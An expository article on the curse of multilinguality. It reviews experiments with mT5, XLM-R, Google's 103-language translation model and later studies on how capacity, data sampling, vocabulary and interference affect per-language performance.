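# The capacity trade-off in multilingual models: why a language can fare worse in a shared model than in one of its own

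## What a multilingual model shares between its languages

A multilingual model is a single neural network that handles text or speech in many languages. Its developers train it on material from all of them, and it uses the same internal numbers for English, Finnish and Swahili. This is cheaper than building and running a separate network for each language, and languages with little written material benefit from being trained alongside those with a lot. But on any one language, the shared model often does worse than a network of the same design and size trained only on that language.

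Google trained its T5 model on English text only. It trained mT5 on text in 101 languages, following T5's recipe as closely as possible. The paper *mT5* (Xue, Constant and colleagues, 2020) compares the two on English reading comprehension, with a score out of 100 for how much a model's answers overlap with the correct ones. The smallest mT5 scored 84.7 and the smallest T5 scored 87.2, a gap of 2.5 points. Between the largest versions, which scored 95.6 and 96.2, the gap was only 0.6 points.

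Conneau, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019) named the effect the curse of multilinguality in *Unsupervised Cross-lingual Representation Learning at Scale*. Arivazhagan, Bapna and colleagues (2019) first measured it on a large scale in *Massively Multilingual Neural Machine Translation in the Wild*. Strictly, the name refers to the fall in performance per language when more languages are added to a model of fixed size. The usual explanation is capacity dilution, meaning that each language has fewer parameters to itself as the number of languages grows. Xiao and Zhu (2026) give this kind of explanation in their textbook, *Foundations of Large Language Models*, where languages compete for parameters once there are too many of them.

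### Parameters, tokens and loss

A model's capacity is how much it can learn. Researchers have no direct measure of capacity, so they usually count parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Large models have billions of them.

For most models, a tokenizer first splits text into tokens, which are pieces from a fixed list called the vocabulary. A common word may have its own entry in the list, while a rare word is split into several pieces. A multilingual model normally has one vocabulary for all its languages (mT5's has 250,000 entries), and each entry has its own parameters.

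During training, the model predicts missing or upcoming tokens, and the loss is its average error. After each small batch of text, an update shifts the parameters slightly in a direction that lowers the loss on that batch.

Some languages have far more training text than others. In mC4, the web collection used to train mT5, English has about 9.7 trillion characters. *UniMax* (Chung, Constant and colleagues, 2023) puts this at more than 92,000 times the amount for Yoruba, the language with the least text. Languages with a lot of text are called high-resource and those with little are called low-resource, and English and Yoruba are the extreme cases.

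### The capacity argument

Spelled out, the explanation by capacity dilution has four premises:

1. A model has a limited number of parameters, and this limits what it can learn.
2. Each language needs some of that capacity for itself, for its words, spelling and grammar.
3. What languages have in common, the model can store once. Training on one language can therefore improve another, an effect known as positive transfer.
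4. Past some number of languages, the capacity that a newcomer takes from the others costs them more than they gain by transfer.

If this is right, performance per language should rise a little as the first languages are added, then fall as more are added, and a larger model should delay the fall.

The parameter count is the only part of the trade-off that designers set. Whether it limits the model is an empirical question, since a network with little to learn may have capacity to spare. Experiments are also needed to determine how much capacity each language needs for itself, how much the languages have in common, and when competition for capacity outweighs the benefit of sharing.

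Each language probably needs some capacity of its own, but the amount may be surprisingly small. Bafna, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *There is No Theoretical Curse of Multilinguality For Embedding Space Structure*, studied the space of vectors in which a model places texts so that similar meanings lie close together. They required that meanings within every language keep the same order of similarity as in a good reference space, and that a text lie closer to its translations than to any text with a different meaning. They then constructed a space that meets both requirements. Each text gets a vector made of a meaning part, which is identical in all languages, and a language tag, which is identical for all texts in that language. Within one language, the tag adds the same amount to every similarity, so the order does not change. Between languages, translations remain nearest neighbours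 as long as the tags differ only slightly.

The tags take up few dimensions. The number of distinguishable tags that fit into a space grows exponentially with its dimensions, so the number of dimensions needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of languages. Bafna and colleagues proved that 30 extra dimensions are enough for 7,000 languages, which is roughly all there are. Mid-sized text models commonly use 768 dimensions.

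This result narrows the premise but does not refute it. Having enough dimensions does not mean having enough parameters, because a network still has to learn each language's words and grammar before it can place a sentence in the space. Bafna and colleagues also assume that all languages share one set of concepts, and they acknowledge that real languages would add some of their own. Still, the result makes it hard to argue that a shared space simply runs out of room.

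The predicted rise and fall occurs in practice, even in very small models. Rahbar (2026), in *The Curse of Multilinguality in Lexical Normalization*, trained a network of 1.49 million parameters to rewrite informal spellings such as "tmrw" in standard form. The data covered twelve languages (counting two mixtures, such as Turkish-German), and Rahbar trained 390 models on random subsets of one to twelve. A score of 1 means perfect correction, and 0 means no improvement over leaving the text unchanged. Averaged over ten of the languages, the score was 0.312 for models trained on one language, 0.316 for two and 0.191 for all twelve, about 40% below the peak. English did best alone, and its score fell from 0.384 to 0.088. Turkish, which had the smallest dataset, did best when trained with five other languages.

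Rahbar left Spanish and Italian out of the average because the model damaged more words than it repaired in both, no matter how many languages it was trained on. The damage was worst when the model was trained on each language alone, and it shrank as other languages were added. The Spanish and Italian datasets contain the fewest examples of words that need changing, so transfer seems to have helped most where the model had the fewest examples to learn from.

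### Four things change at once

Rahbar's curve is what the capacity argument predicts, but other explanations predict it as well. Adding a language to a model of fixed size can change four things:

- There are fewer parameters per language.
- The model may see less of each language. The amount it does see, repeats included, is that language's exposure.
- Each language has fewer entries in the shared vocabulary, so its words break into more pieces and its sentences become longer sequences of tokens.
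- Training updates conflict more often. An update that lowers the loss on Finnish moves parameters that Swahili also uses, and may raise the loss there. Harm of this kind is called interference, or negative transfer.

Capacity dilution, strictly speaking, is only the loss of parameters per language. Other effects of sharing a model can hurt performance even without that loss. For instance, Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025) found in *ATLAS* that models trained on a single language needed more computation to reach a given loss with a multilingual vocabulary than with one made for that language.

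*Capacity Constraints and the Multilingual Penalty for Lexical Disambiguation* (2026) also found that multilingual models were consistently worse than monolingual ones at telling apart the senses of ambiguous words, in both English and Spanish. The multilingual models split more words into several tokens, and their internal vectors were spread less evenly through the available space. In Spanish, they also showed signs of weaker attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on surrounding words. Together, these measurements explained the scores better than whether a model was multilingual. This is a correlation across a limited set of existing models, so it cannot establish which factor lowered the scores.

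### Two ways to run the experiment

Suppose a model has a billion parameters and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, and its developers go from ten languages to twenty. They can fix either the total amount of training or the amount of data for each language. The table shows the consequences of each choice if every language gets an equal share of everything.

| | Ten languages | Twenty, same total training | Twenty, same data per language |
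|---|---|---|---|
| Total training (tokens) | 100 billion | 100 billion | 200 billion |
| Exposure per language (tokens) | 10 billion | 5 billion | 10 billion |
| Parameters per language | 100 million | 50 million | 50 million |
| Vocabulary entries per language | 10,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Each language's share of the updates | 10% | 5% | 5% |

When total training is fixed, performance in a language may drop simply because the model sees less of that language. Fixing the data per language rules this out, but the larger run then gets twice as much training, which could hide part of the harm. Foroutan, Teiletche and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining*, ran both versions when they varied the share of English in a mixture of 30 languages. In one, the total stayed at 100 billion tokens, so adding English left less room for the other languages.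 In the other, the remaining languages kept their 90 billion tokens and English was added on top, up to a total of 225 billion.

Rahbar also repeated the spelling experiment with total data fixed, found a steeper fall (52% instead of 40%), and concluded that the amount of data was not the cause. But in that version a language in the twelve-language model has on average only a twelfth of the data it would have alone, and this lost exposure by itself would make the fall steeper. The version in which data grows with the number of languages is more informative, though exposure may not have stayed constant there either. Rahbar capped training at 8,000 steps of 256 tokens, or about two million tokens, which allows 58 passes over the English data alone but only seven over the pooled data of all twelve languages. Many runs may have stopped before the cap, because training ended once scores no longer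 improved. Rahbar states that the design cannot separate the effects of parameters, exposure and interference.

*Scaling Multilingual Pretraining of Pixel Language Models* (2026) comes closer to doing so. Pixel models read text as an image, so there is no token vocabulary to divide, and the experiment kept data and computation per language constant. Even so, on the four languages common to all the models, the full multilingual model performed worse than the four-language model on all five benchmarks. A larger model more than made up the loss. Since neither exposure nor vocabulary can explain the drop, the likely causes are fewer parameters per language and conflicting updates. The recovery does not show which is responsible, because a larger network also has more room to keep languages from interfering with each other. Adding languages in a script the model already covered hurt performance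 on the original four about as much as adding languages in new scripts.

The choice of which languages to score can also affect the result. An average over all of a model's languages includes smaller and smaller ones as the list grows, so it can fall even if no single language gets worse. Bafna and colleagues trained small text models on up to 100 languages and tested all eight combinations of three choices: total training fixed or growing, equal or realistic shares for the languages, and scores over all languages or over the same ten throughout. The quality of the vector space declined consistently in four of the combinations. At least one measure held steady or improved in each of the other four, which were mostly the ones that kept exposure high for the tested languages.

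All this makes "a monolingual model of the same size" an ambiguous baseline. T5 and mT5 both trained on about a trillion tokens, but T5's were all English and mT5's came from 101 languages, so mT5's deficit in English reflects less training on English as well as less capacity for it. The models also differ in size. The smallest T5 has about 60 million parameters and the smallest mT5 about 300 million, an increase Xue and colleagues attribute to the larger vocabulary. Matching the total parameter count instead would leave the multilingual model with fewer parameters outside its vocabulary, while matching exposure to English would give it far more training overall. These comparisons are all legitimate, but they measure different things.

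### How much of each language the model sees

Real languages do not divide the training evenly, and developers rarely take them in their natural proportions either, since Yoruba would all but vanish next to English. The standard compromise is to raise each language's share of the data to a power and rescale so that the results add up to one. If language $i$ makes up a fraction $p_i$ of the data, its share of training is

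$$q_i = \frac{p_i^{\alpha}}{\sum_j p_j^{\alpha}}$$

where the exponent $\alpha$ normally lies between 0 and 1. At 1 the natural proportions survive, and at 0 all languages get equal shares.

If two languages have 99% and 1% of the data, an exponent of 0.3 gives $0.99^{0.3} \approx 0.997$ and $0.01^{0.3} \approx 0.251$, so the small language gets 0.251 out of 1.248, or about 20%. The last column below assumes that total training equals the size of the whole collection.

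| Exponent | Temperature | Large language | Small language | Passes over the small language's text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 99% | 1% | 1 |
| 0.7 | 1.43 | 96% | 4% | 4 |
| 0.3 | 3.33 | 80% | 20% | 20 |
| 0.2 | 5 | 71% | 29% | 29 |

Many papers give a sampling temperature $T$ instead of an exponent. The two are reciprocals, $\alpha = 1/T$, so a higher temperature means more equal shares. (Arivazhagan and colleagues print $T$ itself as the exponent, but by their description $T = 100$ gives nearly equal shares, which is true only of $1/T$.)

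Xue and colleagues call the choice of exponent a zero-sum game. They settled on 0.3 for mT5 after trying alternatives on a test of whether one sentence follows from another. Raising the exponent to 0.7 raised the Russian score from 81.5% to 82.8% but lowered the Swahili score from 75.4% to 70.6%. Lowering it to 0.2 improved the Urdu score by 0.4 points but reduced scores elsewhere.

Favouring small languages in this way means repeating their existing text. Chung and colleagues calculated that mT5's settings repeat the text of the smallest languages more than 100 times. A model can then overfit, which means that it starts to memorise those texts and its loss on new text in the same language gets worse. In the team's experiments with Yoruba, overfitting was absent in the smallest of three models, weak in the middle one and conspicuous in the largest. A larger model, which is the capacity argument's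 remedy, therefore relieves the shortage of parameters but makes overfitting worse. Repetition may also harm performance in other languages. Chung and colleagues cite a finding by Hernandez and colleagues that repeating 0.1% of the data 100 times can hurt a model as much as halving its size, in which case bad sampling could easily be mistaken for a lack of capacity.

Their own method, UniMax, caps the number of passes over each language's data. Starting with the smallest language, it gives each one an equal share of the remaining budget, up to the cap, and leaves the rest for the larger languages. *Outgrowing the Curse of Multilinguality* (2025) uses a modified version with a cap of six passes, based on earlier evidence that returns diminish quickly after about four.

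## Google's 103-language translation model, 2019

In 2019, Arivazhagan and colleagues at Google measured the trade-off on a large scale by training a single model to translate between English and 102 other languages. They trained it on 25 billion sentence pairs that Google had gathered from the web, with the number per language ranging from 35,000 to about 2 billion.

The model used the same encoder, which read the source sentence, and the same decoder, which wrote the translation, for all 204 directions (102 into English and 102 out of it). A token at the start of each source sentence marked the target language. The model had about 400 million parameters and a vocabulary of 64,000 tokens. As baselines, the team trained a separate bilingual model for each direction, with up to about 375 million parameters and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. Together, the baselines had up to 76 billion parameters.

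### Who gained and who lost

The scores below are in BLEU, which runs from 0 to 100 and measures how many short word sequences a translation shares with a human one. $T$ is the sampling temperature.

| | 25 largest languages | 52 middle languages | 25 smallest languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| From English, bilingual | 29.34 | 17.50 | 11.72 |
| From English, multilingual, $T=1$ | 28.63 | 15.11 | 6.24 |
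| From English, multilingual, $T=5$ | 28.03 | 16.91 | 12.75 |
| From English, multilingual, $T=100$ | 27.20 | 16.84 | 12.87 |
| Into English, bilingual | 37.61 | 31.41 | 21.63 |
| Into English, multilingual, $T=5$ | 33.85 | 30.25 | 26.96 |

At $T=5$, the smallest languages gained 1.0 point in translation from English and 5.3 points into English. The largest languages lost 1.3 points from English and 3.8 into it, and the middle group lost about half a point and a little over one, respectively. Both the small languages' gains and the large languages' losses were greater in translation into English.

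Natural proportions ($T=1$) hurt the large languages less, lowering their scores by only 0.7 points in translation from English, but nearly halved the score of the smallest. Nearly equal shares ($T=100$) helped the smallest languages little more than $T=5$ did, and lowered the scores of the largest by another 0.8 points. Later work largely adopted $T=5$ as its default.

Some of the large languages' loss must come from training less on each one, since each translation direction gets only about 0.5% of the multilingual model's training when all directions have equal shares. Each language's smaller share of the vocabulary mattered less. When Arivazhagan and colleagues cut the shared vocabulary from 64,000 tokens to 32,000, scores for translation into English fell by 0.6 to 0.9 points, and scores for translation from English barely changed.

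The bilingual baselines could also have been stronger. They were trained on batches of 1 million tokens, while the multilingual model was trained on batches of 4 million. In *GPipe*, a paper on training very large networks, Huang, Cheng and colleagues (2018) found, using the same collection of sentence pairs, that this increase in batch size raised the German-to-English score from 31.86 to 32.71. Larger batches would probably have improved the bilingual models' scores, so the table may understate what the large languages lost.

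### From 5 languages to 103

To test the effect of adding languages, Arivazhagan and colleagues trained further models of the same size on 10, 25 and 50 languages. Translation for the ten languages shared by all the models got worse with each increase in the number of languages, especially for languages with a lot of data.

In *Massively Multilingual Neural Machine Translation* (2019), Aharoni, Johnson and Firat had already run a similar experiment with a model of 474 million parameters and at most a million sentence pairs per language. They scored every model on Arabic, French, Russian and Ukrainian.

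| Languages in the model, with English | Average BLEU into English | Average BLEU from English |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 29.5 | 22.8 |
| 25 | 29.4 | 22.2 |
| 50 | 29.2 | 21.2 |
| 75 | 28.7 | 20.1 |
| 103 | 27.2 | 19.6 |

The average score across both directions fell by 2.73 points when the number of languages rose from 5 to 103. Each language's data stayed the same, and the gap remained after the models stopped improving, so a shortage of training updates is not a good explanation.

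Some of the gap could still be an artefact of when training ended. The team kept whichever version of a model did best on a mixture of all its languages, and that version can do badly on a particular language. In a related model, German to English scored 35.05 with the version chosen on the mixture and 38.07 with the one chosen on German alone.

Even with 103 languages, this design beat bilingual baselines by more than 2 points on average over ten languages. With a million sentence pairs or fewer, a bilingual model has little data to learn from, and a language can gain more from the other languages than it loses by sharing capacity with them. A multilingual model can therefore show the curse of multilinguality and still outperform bilingual models.

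Adding languages also helped with pairs that had no training examples. When Arivazhagan and colleagues went from 10 languages to 102, the score for Belarusian to Russian rose from 36.28 to 50.26 and Yiddish to German from 8.97 to 20.00, though French to Chinese fell from 15.07 to 11.83. Aharoni and colleagues found that Ukrainian to Russian rose from 3.02 with 5 languages to 20.23 with 50, then fell to 18.49 with 103. They suggest that a model handling many languages has to represent meaning in a more general way, which it needs to do to translate between pairs it wasn't trained on.

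### Sharing inputs and sharing outputs

Arivazhagan and colleagues then trained two models of the original size, one to translate into English and one to translate from it. The into-English model scored 36.61 on the largest languages, 33.66 on the middle group and 30.56 on the smallest. The largest languages were still 1 point below their bilingual baselines, while the middle group was more than 2 points above and the smallest almost 9 points above. The from-English model scored 28.75, 17.32 and 12.98, less than a point above the shared model in every group.

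Using two models instead of one doubles the total parameters and each direction's share of training, so some improvement in both directions was unsurprising. But translation into English improved by 2.8 to 3.6 BLEU points, while translation from English improved by 0.2 to 0.7. BLEU scores in English and other languages are not strictly comparable, though a difference this large is unlikely to be an artifact of the metric.

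The team's explanation is that when the model translates into English, its decoder always produces English, so every sentence pair in the collection helps improve that output. The decoder of the model that translates from English has to produce 102 languages, and training on Finnish does little to improve its Swahili. That model's encoder gets more English to train on, but this apparently helps little. On this account, languages can share an encoder more easily than a decoder, and most of the competition for capacity takes place in the decoder.

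### Depth against width

Enlarging the model tests the capacity explanation directly. Arivazhagan and colleagues built two versions with 1.3 billion parameters each. The deep version had 48 layers, and the wide version had 24 larger ones.

| From English | 25 largest | 52 middle | 25 smallest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bilingual, up to 375M | 29.34 | 17.50 | 11.72 |
| Multilingual, 400M | 28.03 | 16.91 | 12.75 |
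| Multilingual, 1.3B wide | 28.36 | 16.66 | 11.14 |
| Multilingual, 1.3B deep | 29.46 | 17.67 | 12.52 |

The deep model matched or beat the bilingual baselines in all three groups. The wide model improved on the largest languages, but on the smallest it did worse than both the 400-million-parameter model and the bilingual baselines. The team attributes this to overfitting.

However, the bilingual baselines stayed at 375 million parameters. A model about three and a half times the size of one bilingual model can replace 204 of them, which is very useful for Google. But sharing may still have made translation worse for the large languages, because nobody knows how well a bilingual model of 1.3 billion parameters would have done. The same uncertainty applies to the 6-billion-parameter model of Huang and colleagues, which translated into English and outperformed bilingual models of 350 million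 parameters on 100 language pairs. Most of its improvement was already present at 1.3 billion parameters.

Huang and colleagues also found that depth helped small languages more than width did, but later studies have not supported this as a general rule. In *Beyond English-Centric Multilingual Machine Translation* (2020), which compared models of 1, 2 and 10 billion parameters, wider models translated better and ran faster than deeper ones. In *Scaling Laws of Decoder-Only Models on the Multilingual Machine Translation Task* (2024), Caillaut, Qader and colleagues found that depth and width lowered the loss about equally in models without a separate encoder. Depth does seem particularly useful for multilingual models. In *DeepNet* (2022), which tested networks with up to 1,000 layers, they gained more from extra layers than bilingual models did.

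### Model size, data share and similarity

Shaham, Elbayad and colleagues (2022), in *Causes and Cures for Interference in Multilingual Translation*, enlarged the bilingual baselines along with the multilingual models. They used 15 languages paired with English, with between 156,000 and 52 million sentence pairs each, and four model sizes. These are their BLEU scores from English for the languages with the most and the least data:

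| Parameters | Czech, bilingual | Czech, $T=1$ | Czech, $T=5$ | Gujarati, bilingual | Gujarati, $T=1$ | Gujarati, $T=5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11M | 19.6 | 16.7 | 14.5 | 1.6 | 2.5 | 9.2 |
| 44M | 22.1 | 20.3 | 18.5 | 1.8 | 4.9 | 13.5 |
| 176M | 23.1 | 22.4 | 21.1 | 1.0 | 8.2 | 12.3 |
| 704M | 22.9 | 23.4 | 21.9 | 1.3 | 10.3 | 13.0 |

In the smallest model, Czech lost 3 to 5 points by sharing. In the largest, it gained slightly at $T=1$ and lost a point at $T=5$. At $T=2$, the largest model scored 23.0 on Czech and 12.4 on Gujarati, keeping most of Gujarati's gain without hurting Czech. Shaham and colleagues therefore suspect that a badly chosen temperature partly explains some earlier reports of severe interference.

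To find out what causes interference, they measured it for one language at a time, as the relative difference between the bilingual and the multilingual model's loss:

$$I = \frac{L_{\text{bilingual}} - L_{\text{multilingual}}}{L_{\text{bilingual}}}$$

A negative value means interference, and a positive value means the other languages helped. The team kept 15.2 million English-Spanish pairs fixed and varied everything else.

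A language's similarity to Spanish hardly mattered, as equal amounts of French, Czech, Russian or Chinese data had about the same effect on Spanish. French helped more than the others, and Chinese less, only when the team cut the Spanish data to 118,000 sentence pairs.

The team divided a fixed 15.2 million sentence pairs among one, four or fourteen other languages. The number of languages made almost no difference with the full Spanish data, and with little Spanish data, more languages helped slightly. This fits poorly with the simplest version of the capacity argument, in which each added language takes up some of the parameters for its own words and grammar. In the experiment by Aharoni and colleagues, each new language brought up to a million sentence pairs, so the amount of competing data rose with the number of languages. The added data may therefore have caused the drop in quality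 there.

Interference depended on the size of the model, the amount of Spanish data and the share of Spanish in the mixture. When Spanish made up a fifth of 75 million pairs, interference was severe in the models with 11 and 44 million parameters and absent in the one with 176 million. With 704 million parameters, Spanish clearly benefited from the other languages. In translation into English, interference occurred only in the smallest model, and only when there was plenty of data for the other languages.

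Google's model was tiny relative to its training data. It had one parameter for roughly every 60 sentence pairs, while the smallest model of Shaham and colleagues had one for every 17. At that ratio, one would expect large losses for the languages with the most training data.

### How many parameters a language effectively gets

In *Scaling Laws for Multilingual Neural Machine Translation*, Fernandes, Ghorbani and colleagues (2023) calculated how much of a shared model's capacity each language receives. They used more than 200 models with 20 million to 1 billion parameters. Most of the models translated between English and two other languages. To make capacity the main limit, they used at least 600 million sentence pairs per language and trained the models almost until they stopped improving.

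For a model with $N$ parameters in which language $i$ makes up a fraction $p$ of the training examples, the loss followed

$$L_i(N;p) \approx \beta_{p,i}\,N^{-\alpha_i} + L_\infty^{(i)}$$

Here $L_\infty^{(i)}$ is the loss that no model can get below, and $\alpha_i$ determines how fast the loss approaches it as the model grows. Only the factor $\beta_{p,i}$ depended noticeably on the mixture, and it rose as the language's share shrank.

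Fernandes and colleagues then asked how large a bilingual model would have to be to reach the same loss. They call this size the effective number of parameters, $N_{\text{eff}}$. Setting the two losses equal gives $\beta_{p,i}N^{-\alpha_i} = \beta_{1,i}N_{\text{eff}}^{-\alpha_i}$, and therefore

$$\frac{N_{\text{eff}}}{N} = \left(\frac{\beta_{1,i}}{\beta_{p,i}}\right)^{1/\alpha_i}$$

A language gets the same fraction of a small model as of a large one. For translation from English, this fraction was roughly $p$. A billion-parameter model trained equally on German and Chinese translates into German about as well as a bilingual model with 500 million parameters. Languages with small shares of the training got more than $p$. With a 5% share, German had the effective use of more than 15% of the parameters. For translation into English, a language with a 5% share had the effective use of more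 than 30%. Pairing German with French instead of Chinese made no significant difference.

This is about as close as anyone has come to observing capacity dilution, but the effective number of parameters is only a loss converted into a model size. It doesn't show that some parameters serve only German and others only Chinese, and conflicting updates could produce the same loss. At the smallest shares, the largest models didn't complete one pass over a language's data, and the team had to extrapolate the final loss. A check with three target languages agreed with the predictions from two, but three is far fewer than the 102 languages other than English in Google's model.

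The findings of Fernandes and colleagues seem to contradict those of Shaham and colleagues, probably because the amounts of data differed. If the fraction is constant, a multilingual model never catches up with a bilingual one that grows at the same rate, yet in the table above Czech does catch up. With 52 million pairs, the bilingual Czech model did not improve beyond 176 million parameters, so it had spare capacity and could lose some without getting worse. With 600 million pairs, a bilingual model keeps improving as it grows, so sharing capacity reduces quality at every size. Google's largest languages had up to 2 billion pairs, so bilingual baselines of 1.3 billion parameters would quite likely have beaten the deep model, which outperformed the smaller baselines used in 2019.

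Fernandes and colleagues leave open why translation into English benefits so much more. Combining many languages in one model may be easier for reading than for writing, as Arivazhagan and colleagues thought, or English may be a special case because it was the only shared output language in these experiments.

### Translation with large language models

Many newer translation systems are adapted from a general language model instead of trained from scratch. Shang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Model and Data for Multilingual Machine Translation*, adapted Google's Gemma 3 to 46 languages. Their 12-billion-parameter version averaged 41.2 BLEU when translating from English, against 38.1 for NLLB, a dedicated translation model from 2022 with 54.5 billion parameters. It also narrowly beat a 9-billion-parameter model that covers only 27 languages, scoring 43.5 to 43.3 on the 21 languages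 they share. Those two systems differ in size, starting model and data, so the comparison doesn't isolate how much the additional languages reduced quality, but the loss was evidently small enough for other improvements to offset it.

In some of these systems the asymmetry between directions has reversed. Zheng, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Asymmetric Conflict and Synergy in Post-training for LLM-based Multilingual Machine Translation*, fine-tuned models of 7 and 13 billion parameters on 5 to 50 languages and compared them with models fine-tuned on each language separately. Joint fine-tuning was generally as good or better for translation from English. It was worse for translation into English, and the deficit grew with the number of languages. One group of languages scored 79.0 with joint fine-tuning and 88.9 with separate on COMET, a trained quality metric that also tops out at about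 100. The deficit was smaller in the larger models, but still almost 10 points. Fine-tuning adjusted only a small set of added parameters, and the team ruled out the number of these parameters as the root cause.

Repetition in the training data is a likelier cause of this result than limited capacity, though it looks like a severe curse of multilinguality. Most of the fine-tuning data came from collections that contain the same sentences in every language. When fine-tuned to translate into English, the model therefore has to produce the same English sentence once for each source language, and can memorise it instead of translating.

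Aharoni and colleagues had encountered this problem in 2019. On a collection of translated TED talks, where the English sentences overlap in this way, their into-English model scored 29.35 on four languages, below both the bilingual baselines (31.59) and a model trained in both directions (32.40). On their larger collection, which had no such overlap, the into-English model did better than the two-way model.

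*NiuTrans.LMT* (2025) describes an experiment that distinguishes between the two explanations. When the examples for translating into English and Chinese reused the sentences from the opposite direction, translation into those languages collapsed, and adding more languages made it worse. Replacing these examples with unrelated sentence pairs prevented the collapse. *INVAR-Agri* (2026), a paper on errors in translated farm-machinery manuals, treats this collapse and the overfitting seen in 2019 as the same effect. Zheng and colleagues did not run this control, and suggest instead that models without a separate encoder may represent the source language poorly. But their data has the pattern that caused the collapse in *NiuTrans.LMT*, and each additional language adds another copy of the same English sentences.

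## XLM-R, the hundred-language text model, and the role of its vocabulary

The term "curse of multilinguality" comes from research on models that learn from plain text instead of translations. In 2019, Conneau and colleagues at Facebook AI trained XLM-R, a single network for 100 languages, on 2.5 terabytes of web text. To choose its design, they first trained smaller models on 7 to 100 languages. They took the idea of capacity dilution from the translation experiments of Arivazhagan and colleagues.

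During training, XLM-R learns to predict some of the tokens in a passage, which are hidden from it, using the words on either side. Before it can do a particular task, it needs fine-tuning, which here means further training on labelled examples of that task.

In the main test, XNLI, the model reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither, so random guessing scores about 33%. The test covers 15 languages, but people wrote the training examples only in English, and the other 14 training sets are machine translations. Developers can fine-tune a multilingual model on the English examples alone and measure how well it does in the other languages, or they can fine-tune it on the translations too.

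### From 7 languages to 100

The smaller models had 12 layers and a width of 768, the number of values used internally to represent each token. They were trained on Wikipedia text, and all covered at least English, French, German, Russian, Chinese, Swahili and Urdu.

With these seven languages, XNLI accuracy averaged 71.8%. Expanding to 15 languages raised accuracy, especially for Swahili and Urdu, the two low-resource languages. Beyond that, accuracy fell across all languages, and the average with 100 languages was 67.7%.

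The models were trained on the task only in English. For the other six languages, accuracy may therefore have fallen both because the model knew the language less well and because it transferred what it learned in English less well. The models probably also saw less text in each language as more were added, since the paper mentions no extra training to compensate. That could matter a lot, because Conneau and colleagues also found that an earlier multilingual model had stopped training too soon. Longer training and a better implementation raised its XNLI accuracy from 71.3% to more than 75%, a gain almost as large as the loss from adding 93 languages.

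To test whether a larger model would avoid the fall, they widened the network as they added languages. The number of parameters in a model of this kind is roughly

$$12LH^2 + VH$$

where $L$ is the number of layers, $H$ the width and $V$ the number of vocabulary entries. (This assumes the usual proportions within each layer.) The first term covers the layers and the second the vocabulary. All models had a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, which gives these approximate sizes:

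| Languages | Width | Parameters in layers | Parameters in vocabulary | Layer parameters per language | Vocabulary entries per language |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 768 | 85M | 115M | 12M | 21,400 |
| 30 | 960 | 133M | 144M | 4.4M | 5,000 |
| 100 | 1,152 | 191M | 173M | 1.9M | 1,500 |

The widened 30-language model did as well as the 7-language model, though it had only about a third as many layer parameters and less than a quarter as many vocabulary entries per language. So a model doesn't need to grow in proportion to the number of languages it covers, as one would expect if languages share much of what they need. But the widened 100-language model still did worse than the 7-language model.

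Conneau and colleagues attribute the 100-language model's remaining deficit to its vocabulary, because the 150,000 tokens had to cover many more languages. But that model also had the fewest layer parameters per language, so the result of the widening experiment is consistent with either explanation.

### One model for seven languages, or seven models

The same paper contains a less-quoted comparison with monolingual models. The team trained a separate BERT model (an earlier gap-filling design with layers of the same size) for each of the seven languages, and compared them with one model trained on all seven. These are the XNLI accuracies for the versions trained on web text:

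| Language | Monolingual models, each fine-tuned on its own language | Shared model, fine-tuned on English only | Shared model, fine-tuned on all translated training sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 86.7 | 85.7 | 87.2 |
| French | 81.2 | 78.6 | 82.5 |
| German | 81.2 | 79.5 | 82.9 |
| Russian | 78.2 | 76.4 | 79.7 |
| Chinese | 79.5 | 74.8 | 80.4 |
| Swahili | 70.8 | 71.2 | 75.7 |
| Urdu | 65.1 | 66.9 | 71.5 |
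| Average | 77.5 | 76.2 | 80.0 |

The shared model is 1.3 points worse than the monolingual models or 2.5 points better, depending on how it is fine-tuned. Neither result isolates how much sharing a network hurts performance.

When the shared model scores 76.2%, it has had no task training in French, while the French model has, so some of the deficit must come from this rather than from a lack of capacity. When it scores 80.0%, it has learned the task from several languages at once, whereas a French model can't make use of examples in Russian. The second comparison is the relevant one for someone who wants the best French system, because a multilingual model allows this extra task training. Conneau and colleagues conclude that this advantage can outweigh capacity dilution, though the dilution may remain.

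A cleaner test would be to fine-tune the shared model on French alone and compare it with the French model. The table contains such a comparison only for English, where both models had the same task training. The monolingual model scored 1.0 point higher (86.7 to 85.7), and 2.2 points higher in the versions trained on Wikipedia (84.5 to 82.3). For a high-resource language, then, sharing a model with six others led to a small but visible drop in score. In Swahili and Urdu, the shared model scored higher than the monolingual one, even without task training in those languages.

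The full XLM-R shares its network among 100 languages and loses little more in English. On GLUE, a set of English comprehension tests, it averaged 91.8, against 92.8 for RoBERTa, an English-only model with equally large layers. It lost 1.4 points in judging whether film reviews are positive and nothing in recognising duplicate questions. Again, the models differ in more than the number of languages. English would have made up only about 3% of XLM-R's training, judging by the sizes of its text collections and the sampling exponent of 0.3 described earlier.

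XLM-R also came in a smaller version, XLM-R Base, whose layers are the same size as those of the seven-language model. Fine-tuned on English only, it averages 76.3% on the same seven languages, against 76.2% for the seven-language model in the table. Swahili fell from 71.2% to 66.5%, but Chinese and Urdu improved. XLM-R Base had two advantages that could explain why covering a hundred languages did not lower its average. It very probably had much more training, and its vocabulary had 250,000 tokens instead of 150,000.

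### Enlarging the vocabulary

In XLM-R Base, the vocabulary takes up about 192 million of the 270 million parameters. A developer with a fixed number of parameters therefore has to choose between a larger vocabulary and larger layers.

Conneau and colleagues tested this choice with Wikipedia text in 100 languages. They enlarged the vocabulary from 32,000 tokens to 256,000 and narrowed the network to keep the total parameter count the same. Accuracy on XNLI rose by 2.8 points, even though the layers had far fewer parameters. In a 12-layer model with 200 million parameters in total, for example, the layers would shrink from about 166 million parameters to 50 million.

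In another experiment, "Unsupervised Cross-lingual Representation Learning at Scale" kept the layers unchanged and enlarged the vocabulary from 128,000 tokens to 512,000, which raised accuracy by more than 3 points. That is most of the 4.1 points lost in going from 7 languages to 100. However, the paper doesn't report the same experiment for the seven-language model, which might also have improved.

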